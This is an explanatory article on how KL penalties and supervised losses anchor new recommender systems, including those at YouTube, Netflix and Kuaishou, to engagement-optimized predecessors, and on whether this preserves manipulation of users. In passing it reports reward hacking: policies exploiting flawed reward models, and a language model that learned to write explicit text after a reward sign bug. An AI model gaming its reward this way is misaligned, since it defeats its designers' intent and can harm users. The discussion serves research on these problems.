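# Anchoring recommender systems to policies already optimized for engagement

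## Recommenders as policies, and the penalty for departing from a reference

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user of an online service, such as the next video, the posts at the top of a feed, or the products on a shop's front page. Companies train these systems mostly on records of how users responded to earlier recommendations. Much of this training aims to increase engagement, meaning recorded behavior such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits. Some newer recommenders use reinforcement learning, in which a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to favor the actions that brought higher rewards.

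Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for making the new system behave differently from an existing one. For language models, the existing system is a model that learned largely from human writing. For recommenders, it is often the recommender already in service, or a model fitted to that recommender's records. Engineers may have spent years tuning that recommender for clicks and watch time, so the penalty, though meant as a safeguard, could preserve its faults, including manipulation of users.

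### A feed as a policy

Suppose someone opens a feed of short videos at ten in the evening. The context, x, is everything the service has on record: what she watched before, which device she is using and what time it is. The service must pick one video, a, from a large catalogue to fill the next slot in the feed. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of recommending each item to each user in each situation, and π(a|x) is the probability of recommending video a in context x. If π(a|x) is 0.02 for a cooking lesson, the policy would recommend that lesson on two out of every hundred such evenings. Real feeds fill many slots at once, but one slot is enough for what follows.

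Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe YouTube's recommender, which chooses from millions of videos, in these terms. The context is the user's history, the action is the recommended video, and the reward comes from signals such as clicks and watch time. Because the system cannot be trained on simulated users, it shows videos to real ones, logs what they do, trains a new version on the log, deploys that version and repeats the process.

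The behavior policy, π_b, is the policy that chose the recommendations in the log. Some authors call it the logging policy. At YouTube it was a mixture of several recommenders, most of them outside the team's control. The log holds no responses to videos that the behavior policy never showed, and few to videos that it rarely showed.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation from the YouTube work with ten items, where item 1 is worth one point and item 10 is worth ten. The behavior policy shows item 1 most often, 10 times in 55, and item 10 only once in 55. A learner that ignores this skew recommends items in proportion to reward times past exposure, so it favors items 5 and 6, at about 14% each, and recommends the best item less than 5% of the time. Reweighting each record to account for how likely the behavior policy was to produce it fixes the problem,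 provided that policy showed every item at least occasionally.

### Measuring departure

The reference policy, π_ref, is the policy that a new one pays a penalty for departing from. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_a π(a|x) · log( π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) )

To compute the divergence, we draw videos from the new policy, divide the new policy's probability of picking each one by the reference's, and average the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical policies have a divergence of 0 nats. Suppose a new feed dropped videos that accounted for half of the reference's probability and kept the rest in the same proportions. Every video it still showed would be twice as likely as before, so the divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

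The measure averages over the new policy's own choices, so it heavily penalizes favoring videos that the reference seldom showed, and the penalty is infinite for showing a video that the reference would never show. The penalty for dropping a video that the reference often showed is comparatively small.

Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, calls this direction reverse KL and notes that ordinary supervised training minimizes the opposite one, KL(data‖model). *Rec-R1* (2025) proves this for a policy fitted to another policy's choices, where the training loss equals the divergence from the policy that generated the data plus a constant that training cannot change. So a model trained to predict a recommender's logged choices learns to imitate that recommender. If the log keeps only clicked videos, the model imitates a blend of what the recommender showed and what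 users picked, which has the same reward-times-exposure form as in the simulation.

### The objective and its solution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that made the penalty familiar. People compare answers from a language model, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. The objective at that last step is to choose the policy π that maximizes

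E[r(x,a)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

For a language model, x is a prompt and a is a whole answer; for the feed, x is the context and a is a video. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the general form they share, in which a learner receives a context, picks an action and gets a reward. E[r(x,a)] is the average reward for actions chosen according to π. The reward r is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the true reward, which nobody observes directly. For the feed, the true reward might be benefit that the user would endorse on reflection. β is the penalty strength. The reference is sometimes called the "anchor policy", as in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). The word "anchor" is also useful for any training term, explicit or implicit, that holds a new policy near a reference.

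The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

π*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting the definition of π* into the formula for KL(π‖π*) and rearranging shows that the objective equals β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at most zero and equals zero only when π is π*, so π* is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

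So training starts from the reference's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets this as Bayesian inference, with the reference as the prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) shows that for each β, π* earns the highest expected reward of any policy within some fixed limit on KL divergence from the reference. A designer can therefore get the same policy by setting either a penalty on departure or a limit on it.

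This example uses invented numbers for the evening feed to illustrate the effect of β. The catalogue has three videos, and r is the user's predicted answer, from 0 to 1, to a survey question about whether the video was worth their time.

| Policy | Cooking lesson (r = 1) | Football highlights (r = 0.5) | Celebrity feud (r = 0) | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
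| β = 10 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.0008 |
| β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.55 |

As β goes to infinity, the solution becomes the reference. As β goes to zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring video among those the reference gives some chance. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, stresses that the formula only reweights what the reference already supports. If every score lies between −B and B, no item's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of exp(2B/β).

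Between those extremes, the reference sets the relative probabilities of videos with equal reward. When one such video's probability is divided by another's, the exponential factors cancel, leaving the same ratio as under the reference. In *GARDO*, a paper on image generators, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) treat this as a defect. They argue that the reference is typically suboptimal, and that a good image that was less likely under the reference stays less likely.

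Whether β is small depends on the scale of the reward. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* that published generative recommenders, which produce an item's identifier token by token, set β to 0.001 if they keep a KL term at all. In their analysis, the reward for an item is the chance that it is the user's next choice. At β = 0.001, the exact solution multiplies an item's odds against a rival by about 22,000 for each percentage point by which its chance exceeds the rival's. Actual training stops well short of that solution. On a dataset of office products, the entropy of their policy fell from 6.0 to 3.1 nats. Entropy measures the policy's spread over items and is zero when the policy always picks the same one.

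### Why language-model trainers adopted the penalty

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons. Its scores are informative near those examples, but farther away it extrapolates. Optimization makes the resulting errors worse than random ones, because training a policy to score highly pushes it toward outputs the reward model overrates.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) faced this problem early, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their reference was GPT-2, a model trained on web text, which they first trained further on books for the writing-style tasks. In the simplest setup, labelers compared passages written by the reference, so the reward model, r, was trained only on such text. The penalty kept the new policy from moving "too far from the range where r is valid". It also preserved variety and kept the text coherent, which mattered because the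 labelers were judging only style. When the team removed the penalty in a test that rewarded positive sentiment, the model produced ungrammatical strings of repeated cheerful words.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) varied the strength of the penalty and asked people to rate the resulting summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries, but more made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller proxies on its labels, in order to measure this curve in more detail. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, approximately following the formula d·(a − b·log d), where d is the square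 root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants.

Gao and his co-authors found, however, that an explicit KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the reference policy. The penalty acted much like stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their evidence suggests that staying close to the reference policy is what protects the model, and that the penalty is one of several ways to do that.

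How close a policy should stay to its reference depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call a fixed divergence budget around a reference the "consensus recipe" against over-optimization. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. More data therefore justifies a larger budget, but squaring the number of comparisons only roughly doubles the useful budget.

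According to Lambert, several 2026 recipes for reasoning models and agents drop the penalty, partly because programs can check mathematical answers and code, and checked rewards are much harder to exploit than learned ones. No program can check whether an evening of videos was good for someone, so a recommender's reward remains a proxy and the original reason for an anchor still applies.

That reason depends on the reward being trustworthy near the reference, not on the reference being good. In an experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, a bug flipped the sign of the reward, and also flipped the penalty in such a way that the model still stayed close to natural language. The labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write such text from innocent openings, while the penalty kept it fluent.

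### The argument in five premises

No single paper appears to make the full case against anchored recommenders. The argument below combines parts of it found in work on language models and on recommenders.

1. The penalty keeps the new policy near its reference.
2. In recommenders, that reference is the deployed system or a model of its logs.
3. Optimization for engagement shaped the deployed system.
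4. This shaping gave the system manipulative tendencies, meaning that it tends to recommend items which influence users in ways they would not endorse.
5. A language model's reference is closer to a neutral human baseline.

Conclusion: anchoring a recommender to its predecessor preserves manipulative tendencies, and the success of the same penalty in language models is no reassurance.

Premises 1 and 2 are technical. Premise 1 depends on mathematics and on the β that engineers choose. Premise 2 concerns how they build training pipelines, and a reader can check it against published recipes. For instance, Chen, Yang and colleagues report that generative recommenders with a fixed reference use the model from an earlier training stage as that reference, typically one fitted to logged next items.

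Premises 3 and 4 are both empirical, but they need different evidence. Premise 3 is about what companies optimized, which their own engineers have often described. Premise 4 is about how that optimization affected the recommendations and the people who saw them. Someone could accept premise 3 and doubt premise 4, since a system tuned for watch time might simply have become good at finding videos people like. Stiennon and colleagues touch on both premises when they cite YouTube's promotion of click-bait as a case where a simple metric poorly captures what designers intend, though promoting click-bait is a narrower charge than manipulation.

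Premise 5 requires only that a model of human writing be closer to neutral than a recommender tuned for engagement. This can be true even if human writing is not harmless, and Rafailov and colleagues say that language models learn from people with all sorts of goals, some of them undesirable to imitate. The comparison does presuppose some account of what neutral means for each kind of model.

The first half of the conclusion depends only on premises 1 to 4. If premise 5 were false, an anchored recommender would be no less manipulative, and language models would have a similar problem.

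## Where the old recommender enters the training of the new one

Premise 2 is that the reference for a new recommender is the deployed system or a model of its logs. Searching the training code for a KL term would miss most cases, because a new recommender can also inherit the old one's choices through the records it learns from, a supervised loss used alongside reinforcement learning, or the way it selects items once in service. The recipes below come mostly from Netflix and from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, and other services may work differently.

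### A penalty for leaving the logging policy

Liang and Vlassis (2022), in *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems*, want to raise the expected reward J(π) of a new policy using records that an old policy produced. The usual remedy is the one YouTube applied, which reweights each record by π(a|x)/π_b(a|x). These ratios become erratic when the two policies differ a lot. In their experiments, policies trained this way overshot, ending up far from the logging policy with no easy way to control the distance. So they subtract a penalty instead:

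J(π) − β · E_x[KL(π‖π_b)] ≤ J(π)

The left side never exceeds the expected reward, because a KL divergence is never negative, and the two sides are equal when π is π_b. A policy that scores higher on the left side than π_b does must therefore earn more than π_b. The best such policy is the familiar solution, now with the behavior policy as the reference:

π*(a|x) ∝ π_b(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β)

Engineers often cannot compute π_b(a|x), since a large service chooses items through many interacting stages, but they don't need to. Fitting a neural network π to π* means maximizing the average of log π(a|x) over items drawn from π*, and that average equals

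(1/Z(x)) · Σ_a π_b(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β) · log π(a|x)

The sum is an average over items drawn from π_b, and the log consists of exactly such items. Z(x) is the same for every item in a context, so leaving it out does not change which policy is best there. What remains is an objective that needs only the n logged records:

maximize (1/n) · Σ_i exp(r_i/β) · log π(a_i|x_i)

This is ordinary next-item training in which records with higher rewards get more weight. The penalty and π_b no longer appear, but the optimum is still π* because the old recommender determined which items are in the log and how often.

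Liang and Vlassis subtract from each reward the old policy's average reward in the same context. This keeps the weights from growing too large and leaves the exact solution unchanged. They also estimate the KL divergence from the logging policy and report it next to the usual accuracy measures, so a team can see before deployment how far a candidate would depart from the current system.

They say this suits recommenders because earlier policies are "typically of decent quality" and because companies retrain often, so small improvements add up. Quality here means expected reward (their example is user engagement), so the remark is about performance rather than safety.

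### Weighted imitation of the log

The same calculation works for any non-negative weights. If training maximizes the weighted average of log π(a|x) over logged items, and w(x,a) is the average weight of item a in context x, then the policy approaches π_b(a|x)·w(x,a), rescaled to sum to one.

| Weight on each logged item | Policy that training approaches |
|---|---|
| 1 for every item | π_b |
| the reward r | π_b · r |
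| exp(r/λ) | π_b · exp(r/λ) |
| 1 if a filter keeps the record, 0 if not | π_b · (share of the item's records that the filter keeps) |

The old recommender, π_b, is a factor in every row. A team that fine-tunes on selected log records anchors its model to π_b, even if no one thinks of this as a penalty.

In *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders*, Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) argue for the exponential weights, where the temperature λ plays the role of β. They argue that reward models are weak in this field because a user responds to only a tiny part of the catalogue. Predicted rewards for everything else are mostly guesses, and relying on them invites over-optimization. Weighted imitation uses only the rewards that users gave.

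They compared the methods on two sets of film ratings from MovieLens, book reviews from Amazon, and proprietary data from Netflix. All methods started from the same type of generative recommender, pretrained on each dataset. The competing methods included proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. Both used a learned reward model, which DPO needed to pick the better of two recommendations. They used a score called NDCG@10 to measure how close to the top of its list each policy ranked a held-out item that the user had rated at least 4.5.

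| Dataset | Items | Exponential weights | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 3,706 | +12.3% | −76.8% | −93.0% |
| MovieLens 20M | 26,744 | +9.1% | −33.6% | −88.8% |
| Amazon Books | 695,762 | +8.5% | −71.3% | −97.6% |
| Netflix | thousands | +106.2% | −4.9% | −99.3% |

The first three rows show the change relative to plain imitation of the log, and the Netflix row shows the change relative to weighting by r itself. PPO's 4.9% loss on Netflix is fairly small, but its score over the top 50 items fell by 24%.

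The reward model was poor. On MovieLens 1M its mean squared error was 1.22, against 0.92 for predicting each film's average rating. PPO raised the average score from the reward model by 15.8% on that dataset but lost three quarters of its ranking accuracy, as expected when a policy exploits a bad reward. DPO's failure is harder to explain this way, because DPO also lowered the average score, by 12.8%, so something other than successful over-optimization must have gone wrong.

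The test also favors policies that stay close to the log. The held-out items come from users' recorded histories, so a policy gets no credit for a good recommendation that the user never came across. Some of the collapse in the table may therefore reflect policies moving away from the log rather than making worse recommendations. In MovieLens, people rate films they may have seen anywhere, so the "logging policy" is partly the viewers' own choice, whereas in a short-video feed the app picks nearly everything.

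Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that, with exact rewards, the tilted policy's reward is never lower than π_b's. With noisy rewards, it falls short by at most 2σ·√(2·log(2|A|/δ)) in a given context with probability 1 − δ, where σ measures the noise and |A| is the number of items. They stress that this bound grows only slowly with the number of items, but the guarantee is still weak at realistic noise levels. For the 3,706 films of MovieLens 1M, with σ at one star and δ at 0.05, the bound allows a loss of almost ten stars on a five-star scale.

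The choice of λ has a clearer empirical basis. On all three public datasets, every accuracy measure rose and then fell as λ increased, peaking at roughly 0.5 to 1.0. Larger values left the policy too similar to the log, and smaller ones made it fit noise in the ratings. If the rewards are raw stars, one extra star multiplies a record's weight by 7.4 at λ = 0.5 and by 2.7 at λ = 1. The best-performing policies therefore kept a good deal of π_b, although the test favors policies that do so.

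A small λ also makes training favor items that divide viewers over items with the same average reward that everyone likes equally. Suppose half the viewers in some context give one video a reward of 1 and half give it 0, while everyone gives a second video 0.5. At λ = 0.5, the average weight is about 4.2 for the first video and 2.7 for the second, so training would favor the first by about three to two.

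### Supervised training on what the old system showed

OneRec, Kuaishou's generative recommender, has no KL term but still learns from its predecessor at two stages. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that represents each video by three tokens and predicts them from the user's history. Pretraining used about 100 billion samples, each a video that Kuaishou's older multi-stage system had shown to a user. The team says the pretrained model only fits the distribution of these exposures, which leaves it "unable to break through the ceiling of traditional recommendations."

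The researchers treat the old system's influence as a limit on performance and use reinforcement learning to get past it. For 1% of users, the model generates 512 candidate videos, and a reward model scores each one using a neural network that learns to combine signals such as clicks, long views and likes. Because the candidates come from the model and not from the log, this step can favor videos that the old system would not have recommended.

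The new model was able to outperform the old system despite learning from it. In one test with predicted viewing as the reward, the model without reinforcement learning raised time spent in the app by 1.66% over the old system when it generated 512 candidates per request. Reinforcement learning brought this to 1.75%. With only 32 candidates, reinforcement learning moved the figure from −0.10% to +0.39%. The larger gain came from having more candidates, and the model had learned most of what makes a good candidate from the old system's exposures.

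Supervised training continues during reinforcement learning. The team filters out the bottom 50% of exposure sessions by play duration and trains on the rest with the same next-item loss. They dropped the KL penalty because, they say, this supervised loss already keeps the model stable. According to the last row of the first table, training on the filtered data favors a policy proportional to π_b times the share of each video's exposures that survive the filter. The loss therefore anchors the new model to the old recommender, with an added preference for long viewing. For example, if two videos had equal exposure, but 80% of one's exposures and 40% of the other's survived the filter, the model would learn to recommend the first twice as often.

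A supervised loss holds a policy in place differently from the usual KL penalty. Write d(a|x) for the distribution of the retained records and c for the weight on the supervised loss. The combined objective is

E[r(x,a)] + c · Σ_a d(a|x) · log π(a|x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every item in the log,

π(a|x) = c · d(a|x) / (ν(x) − r(x,a))

where ν(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The reference is still a factor, and a higher reward still raises an item's probability, but low-reward items fade much more slowly. In the evening feed, a KL penalty with β = 0.1 cut the celebrity feud video from 0.50 to 0.0001. A supervised loss with c = 0.1, on data with the same proportions as the reference, leaves it at about 0.05.

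The supervised loss heavily penalizes a policy that stops showing an item in the log, because log π(a|x) falls without limit as the item's probability approaches zero. The usual KL penalty for dropping the item is small. OneRec's actual updates rescale rewards within each group of candidates and limit each step, so this calculation indicates only the direction of the difference. Still, replacing a KL penalty with a supervised loss on old exposures could make harmful habits more likely to persist.

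The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) keeps the supervised stage, partly to prevent the model from "deviating too far from the pretrained model". The deployed version replaces the reward model with a reward based on real viewing. The user's watch time for each video is ranked against their own history with videos of similar length, and the video counts as positive if that rank is in the top quarter of the batch. A video counts as negative if the user pressed "dislike", and all other videos have no effect.

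With this change, the old system also influences reinforcement learning. The update needs the probability with which the earlier policy chose each video. Nobody can recover that probability for videos from the older multi-stage system, so the team substitutes the new model's current probability. The ratio between the two is then always one, and for a positive video the gradient is that of log π(a|x), as in imitation learning. On those records, the reinforcement learning step therefore trains the model to copy the old system's most-watched recommendations.

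OneRec was serving 25% of traffic by then, so the team could test how much the source of the training records matters. They trained one model only on exposures from the old system and another on a mix of those and OneRec's own, with about the same total number of samples. In the main Kuaishou app, the model trained only on old exposures had 5.0% fewer comments and 0.9% fewer video views than the first OneRec, while time in the app rose by 0.17%. With the mixed data, comments rose by 6.4%, video views by 0.7%, and time in the app by 0.23%. On these measures the old system's exposures were the poorer training data, although a model often benefits from learning from its own actions, whatever system preceded it.

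As OneRec takes over more traffic, more of the logged data comes from its own recommendations, and the anchor gradually becomes OneRec itself. According to the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), the original OneRec trained only on sequences of items, while its successors also train on written descriptions and general reasoning data. The descriptions give the newest model a second source of knowledge about what an item contains. To make recommendations, it still has to predict which items a user will engage with next, and people using a feed mostly engage with what the system has shown them.

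### Anchoring while the recommender runs

The anchor can also act after training has finished. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* describes a system for Kuaishou's live streams in which the generator learns by next-item prediction alone, which its designers say "merely fits the exposure item distribution of existing online systems". A small additional network estimates the chance of a desired response, such as a click. The generator builds each item's identifier one code at a time, and at each step the system ranks the possible next codes j by

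log P(j) + R(j)/β

Here P is the generator's probability and R is the log of the predicted odds of a click. This ranking is equivalent to ranking by P(j)·exp(R(j)/β), so the generator serves as π_ref. At β = 1, the system multiplies each code's probability by its odds of a click, so a code with a predicted 20% chance of a click gains a factor of 2.25 over one with a 10% chance.

The generator has more influence than the formula implies, because the system saves computation by first shortlisting codes by P alone and only then considering their rewards. A code left off the shortlist is excluded, however high its predicted reward. Of the three versions, the one that uses the least computation has a single shortlist for all partial identifiers together, which excludes still more.

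The company can change goals without retraining because the reward never alters the generator, so every new goal starts from the same model of past exposures. In offline tests, steering toward gifts to streamers raised the predicted gift rate by 5.7% and slightly lowered predicted clicks. In a two-week live test, steering toward clicks raised the click rate by 0.39% and watch time by 0.69%. Moderate values of β worked best on the public datasets.

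### A limit on step size is a different thing

Many reinforcement learning methods also compare the new policy with an older one, and papers often call that older policy the "reference", which invites confusion. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common example. It samples a group of outputs, gives each an advantage A according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average, and maximizes

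min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ), where ρ = π(a|x)/π_old(a|x)

The clip function limits the ratio to between 1−ε and 1+ε. With ε = 0.2, training gains nothing from raising a good item's probability beyond 1.2 times its value under π_old. But π_old is a recent copy of the model being trained. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) refreshes it at the start of each epoch and trains for 500 epochs. If an item's probability grew by the full 20% each epoch, it could rise from 0.001 to nearly 1 in 38 epochs.

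The same holds for a KL penalty whose reference keeps moving. Suppose each round ends at the exact solution and the result becomes the next reference. After n rounds the policy is

π_n(a|x) ∝ π_0(a|x) · exp(n·r(x,a)/β)

which is what a single round with penalty strength β/n would have produced. In the evening feed, a hundred rounds at β = 10 would take the cooking lesson from 0.20 to 0.99, as one round at β = 0.1 did. The starting policy π_0 does leave a permanent trace, since items with equal rewards keep their original proportions however many rounds there are. Beyond that, a moving reference sets how fast the policy changes and not where it ends up.

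Whether something is an anchor therefore depends on the time period. Liang and Vlassis's logging policy stays fixed during a training run, so it is an anchor for that run. If the company then deploys the result, logs new data and trains again, the reference changes. Over many such cycles, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it ends up from the original.

Zheng and colleagues propose gradient-bounded policy optimization (GBPO), and OneRec-V2 uses an earlier form of it. Instead of clipping, GBPO divides π by the larger of π_old and π when an item's advantage is positive, and by the larger of π_old and 1 − π when the advantage is negative. This prevents any single item from causing a huge update. In GRPO, that can happen when the model lowers the probability of an item that has become much more likely than it was under π_old. GBPO is no more an anchor than GRPO,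 because its π_old is the same refreshed copy.

The team also added a separate anchor, a supervised loss on recorded user histories with a tenth of the weight of the reinforcement learning term. They call it a "distributional anchor" against reward hacking. Even with this anchor, GRPO collapsed on all three Amazon product datasets for one of the two model types. On toys, its best checkpoint put the right item in the top ten in 4.7% of cases, compared with 5.8% for the supervised model it started from and 7.2% for GBPO. In these experiments, the form of the update mattered a great deal, and a weak anchor combined with clipping was not enough to keep training stable.

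### When the old system also supplies the reward

*OneMall* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Kuaishou's generative recommender for shopping. In the older system, one model retrieved candidates and a ranking model ordered them. The new generator replaces the retrieval stage, and the ranking model already in service becomes its reward model, so the deployed system determines what counts as a good recommendation. The reward is a weighted sum of the ranker's predictions, including the chance of a click (weight 1), the chance of a click followed by a purchase (weight 30), and a measure of sales value (weight 1).

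The paper's "reference model" is a periodically refreshed copy of the new policy, so it limits only step size. The lasting anchor is again supervised next-item prediction, which has twice the weight of reinforcement learning in the total loss. Zhang and colleagues found that giving reinforcement learning too much weight made the model worse at predicting item codes and less likely to produce codes that match a real product. With their chosen weights, GRPO raised the average reward of the top ten candidates from 0.249 to 0.261, as scored by the ranker used in training.

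A ranker predicts how people behave, and its predictions are least reliable for products that the old recommender rarely showed. One could object that a prediction is not a policy, and a perfect ranker would indeed give a user the same scores whichever recommender had collected the data. The old system would then affect those scores only through the choice of what to predict, in this case clicks and purchases, and through any changes it had already caused in what people want.

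The deployed ranker would influence the new model even without an anchor. If Kuaishou removed the supervised loss and every other constraint, the new model would concentrate on the products the ranker scores highest.

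## What a tilted reference does to the trained policy

Most of these training methods keep the old recommender's probabilities as a factor in the new policy. If years of optimization for clicks and watch time shaped those probabilities, the new policy inherits part of the old objective. A short derivation shows how much, and tests premise 1, that the penalty keeps the new policy near its reference.

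### The old objective as a hidden reward

Let π_0 be the policy a service would have had if nobody had optimized it for engagement, and let e(x,a) be an engagement score, such as predicted watch time. Suppose past optimization multiplied each item's probability by an engagement tilt, exp(e/α), so that

π_b(a|x) ∝ π_0(a|x) · exp(e(x,a)/α)

A small α means heavy optimization. A team now trains a new policy with reward r and a KL penalty toward π_b. Substituting π_b into the exact solution gives

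π*(a|x) ∝ π_0(a|x) · exp( e(x,a)/α + r(x,a)/β )

The engagement score is still there at full strength, even if r has nothing to do with engagement.

The objective contains it too. A lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the negative KL divergence into the new policy's entropy plus the average log-probability that the reference gives to the new policy's choices. The penalty therefore acts partly as a reward for choosing what the reference favored. Since log π_b equals log π_0 + e/α minus a constant,

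E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_b) = E[r + (β/α)·e] − β·KL(π‖π_0) − constant

Anchoring to the old recommender is the same as anchoring to π_0 and adding engagement to the reward with weight β/α. This weight rises with the penalty strength β, so a team that raises β to guard against errors in r also gives engagement more weight relative to r.

The closest published result comes from robot control. *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the old policy is optimal for some old reward plus an entropy bonus of weight α, and that β equals α. KL-regularized training then maximizes the sum of the old and new rewards. Wang, Zhu and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want a robot to keep its skills while learning an extra requirement.

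In one experiment, a simulated cheetah learned to run and was then retrained with a reward only for limiting the angle of its hind leg. Without an anchor, its score on the running task fell from 5,896 to −1,150. With a KL penalty toward the old policy, the score fell only to 5,776, while the average leg angle dropped from 0.54 to 0.36. The retraining never used the running reward, so the anchor must have preserved the running.

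The effect was much weaker for two other simulated robots. A hopper's score fell from 3,689 to 2,400 and an ant's from 4,581 to 369, about the same as or worse than with no anchor. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their assumptions that the old policy is optimal and has the exponential form, which may not hold for a real policy. The penalties were also far weaker, at 0.001 and 0.0001, against 0.13 for the cheetah. When they gave the old policy's log-probability a larger weight of 0.01, the scores recovered to 2,952 and 1,341. How much of an old objective survives seems to depend on both the penalty and how faithfully the old policy's probabilities encode that objective.

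Xiao, Li and colleagues describe the same inheritance in language models as a bias in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). A trained model's odds between two answers are the reference's odds multiplied by the odds that the reward implies, so the reference's bias passes through even when the reward represents human preferences perfectly. Replacing KL with another f-divergence (a measure that averages some function of the probability ratio) does not remove the bias, because the trained model's probability for an answer still includes the reference's probability as a factor.

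The proposed remedy drops the reference for plausible answers and rewards entropy instead. On Llama-2-7B with β = 1, this reduced the divergence between the model's choices and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. Much of the mismatch remained, so the reference was not the only cause. The method still needed the reference to determine which answers were plausible.

### Where the exponential form comes from

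Writing π_b in the exponential form requires only that it cover the same items as π_0, since we can then define e as α·log(π_b/π_0). The stronger assumption is that this e tracks engagement.

Several ordinary ways of training a recommender would produce this tilt. Training with an engagement reward and a KL penalty toward π_0 produces it exactly, by the standard solution to that objective. Repeatedly imitating clicked items also produces it. Each round multiplies an item's probability by its click rate c, so after n rounds the factor is cⁿ, or exp(n·log c). In this case, e is log c and α is 1/n.

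*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar mechanism in image generators that learn from the pictures users pick. In its model, a user sees K candidates and picks one, with probability proportional to exp(r). In the limit of large K, each round of retraining multiplies probabilities by exp(r). Training for t rounds is then equivalent to KL-regularized training with β = 1/t, even though no one computes a reward or a penalty.

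Smaller choice sets weaken the effect. Suppose 20% of candidate videos are compulsive, and a user is twice as likely to pick any given compulsive video as any given other video. One round of retraining raises the compulsive share to 33% with very large choice sets, but only to 29% with sets of four.

In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), users choose according to two different rewards, so each round produces a mixture of two tilts rather than a single exponential tilt. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) proves that retraining can still converge on the highest-reward outputs when individual preferences vary. A recommender conditions on each user's history, which removes some but not all of this variation.

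### From 20% to 60%, and partway back

In an example with invented numbers, the catalogue consists of compulsive items, which people keep watching but would not endorse on reflection, and valued items. Compulsive items make up 20% of recommendations under π_0, so their odds are 1 to 4. An engagement tilt of ln 6 (about 1.79) in log-odds multiplies those odds by six, making them 6 to 4 and raising the compulsive share to 60%.

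A team now trains a replacement with a reward that has no engagement term and favors valued items by r/β = ln 2. This halves the odds against valued items to 3 to 4.

| Reference | r/β in favor of valued items | Compulsive share | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_b | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| π_b | ln 2 | 42.9% | 0.06 |
| π_b | ln 6 | 20% | 0.33 |
| π_b | ln 12 | 11.1% | 0.52 |
| π_0 | ln 2 | 11.1% | 0.03 |

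The new policy is better than its predecessor, but it still recommends compulsive items more than twice as often as π_0 did. With the same reward and β, anchoring to π_0 would have reduced the share of compulsive items to 11.1%. Reaching that share from π_b would require a reward term 3.6 times as strong and a divergence of 0.52 nats. Undoing the old tilt alone takes r/β = ln 6 and a divergence of 0.33 nats.

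Two groups are enough for this calculation. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves that KL divergence is exactly the sum of two terms, one for the change in the groups' shares and one for changes within each group. In the example, the tilt and the reward treat all items in a group alike, so the second term is zero. A real update would also change the relative probabilities of items within each group, which would increase the divergence for the same change in shares.

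### Small steps add up

The share of compulsive items could have risen from 20% to 60% even if every round of training had an anchor. When the reference is reset to the latest policy after each round, k rounds at β amount to one round at β/k. Twenty rounds that each add 0.09 to the log-odds of compulsive items are therefore enough to produce that rise, which would take five years for a team that retrains every quarter.

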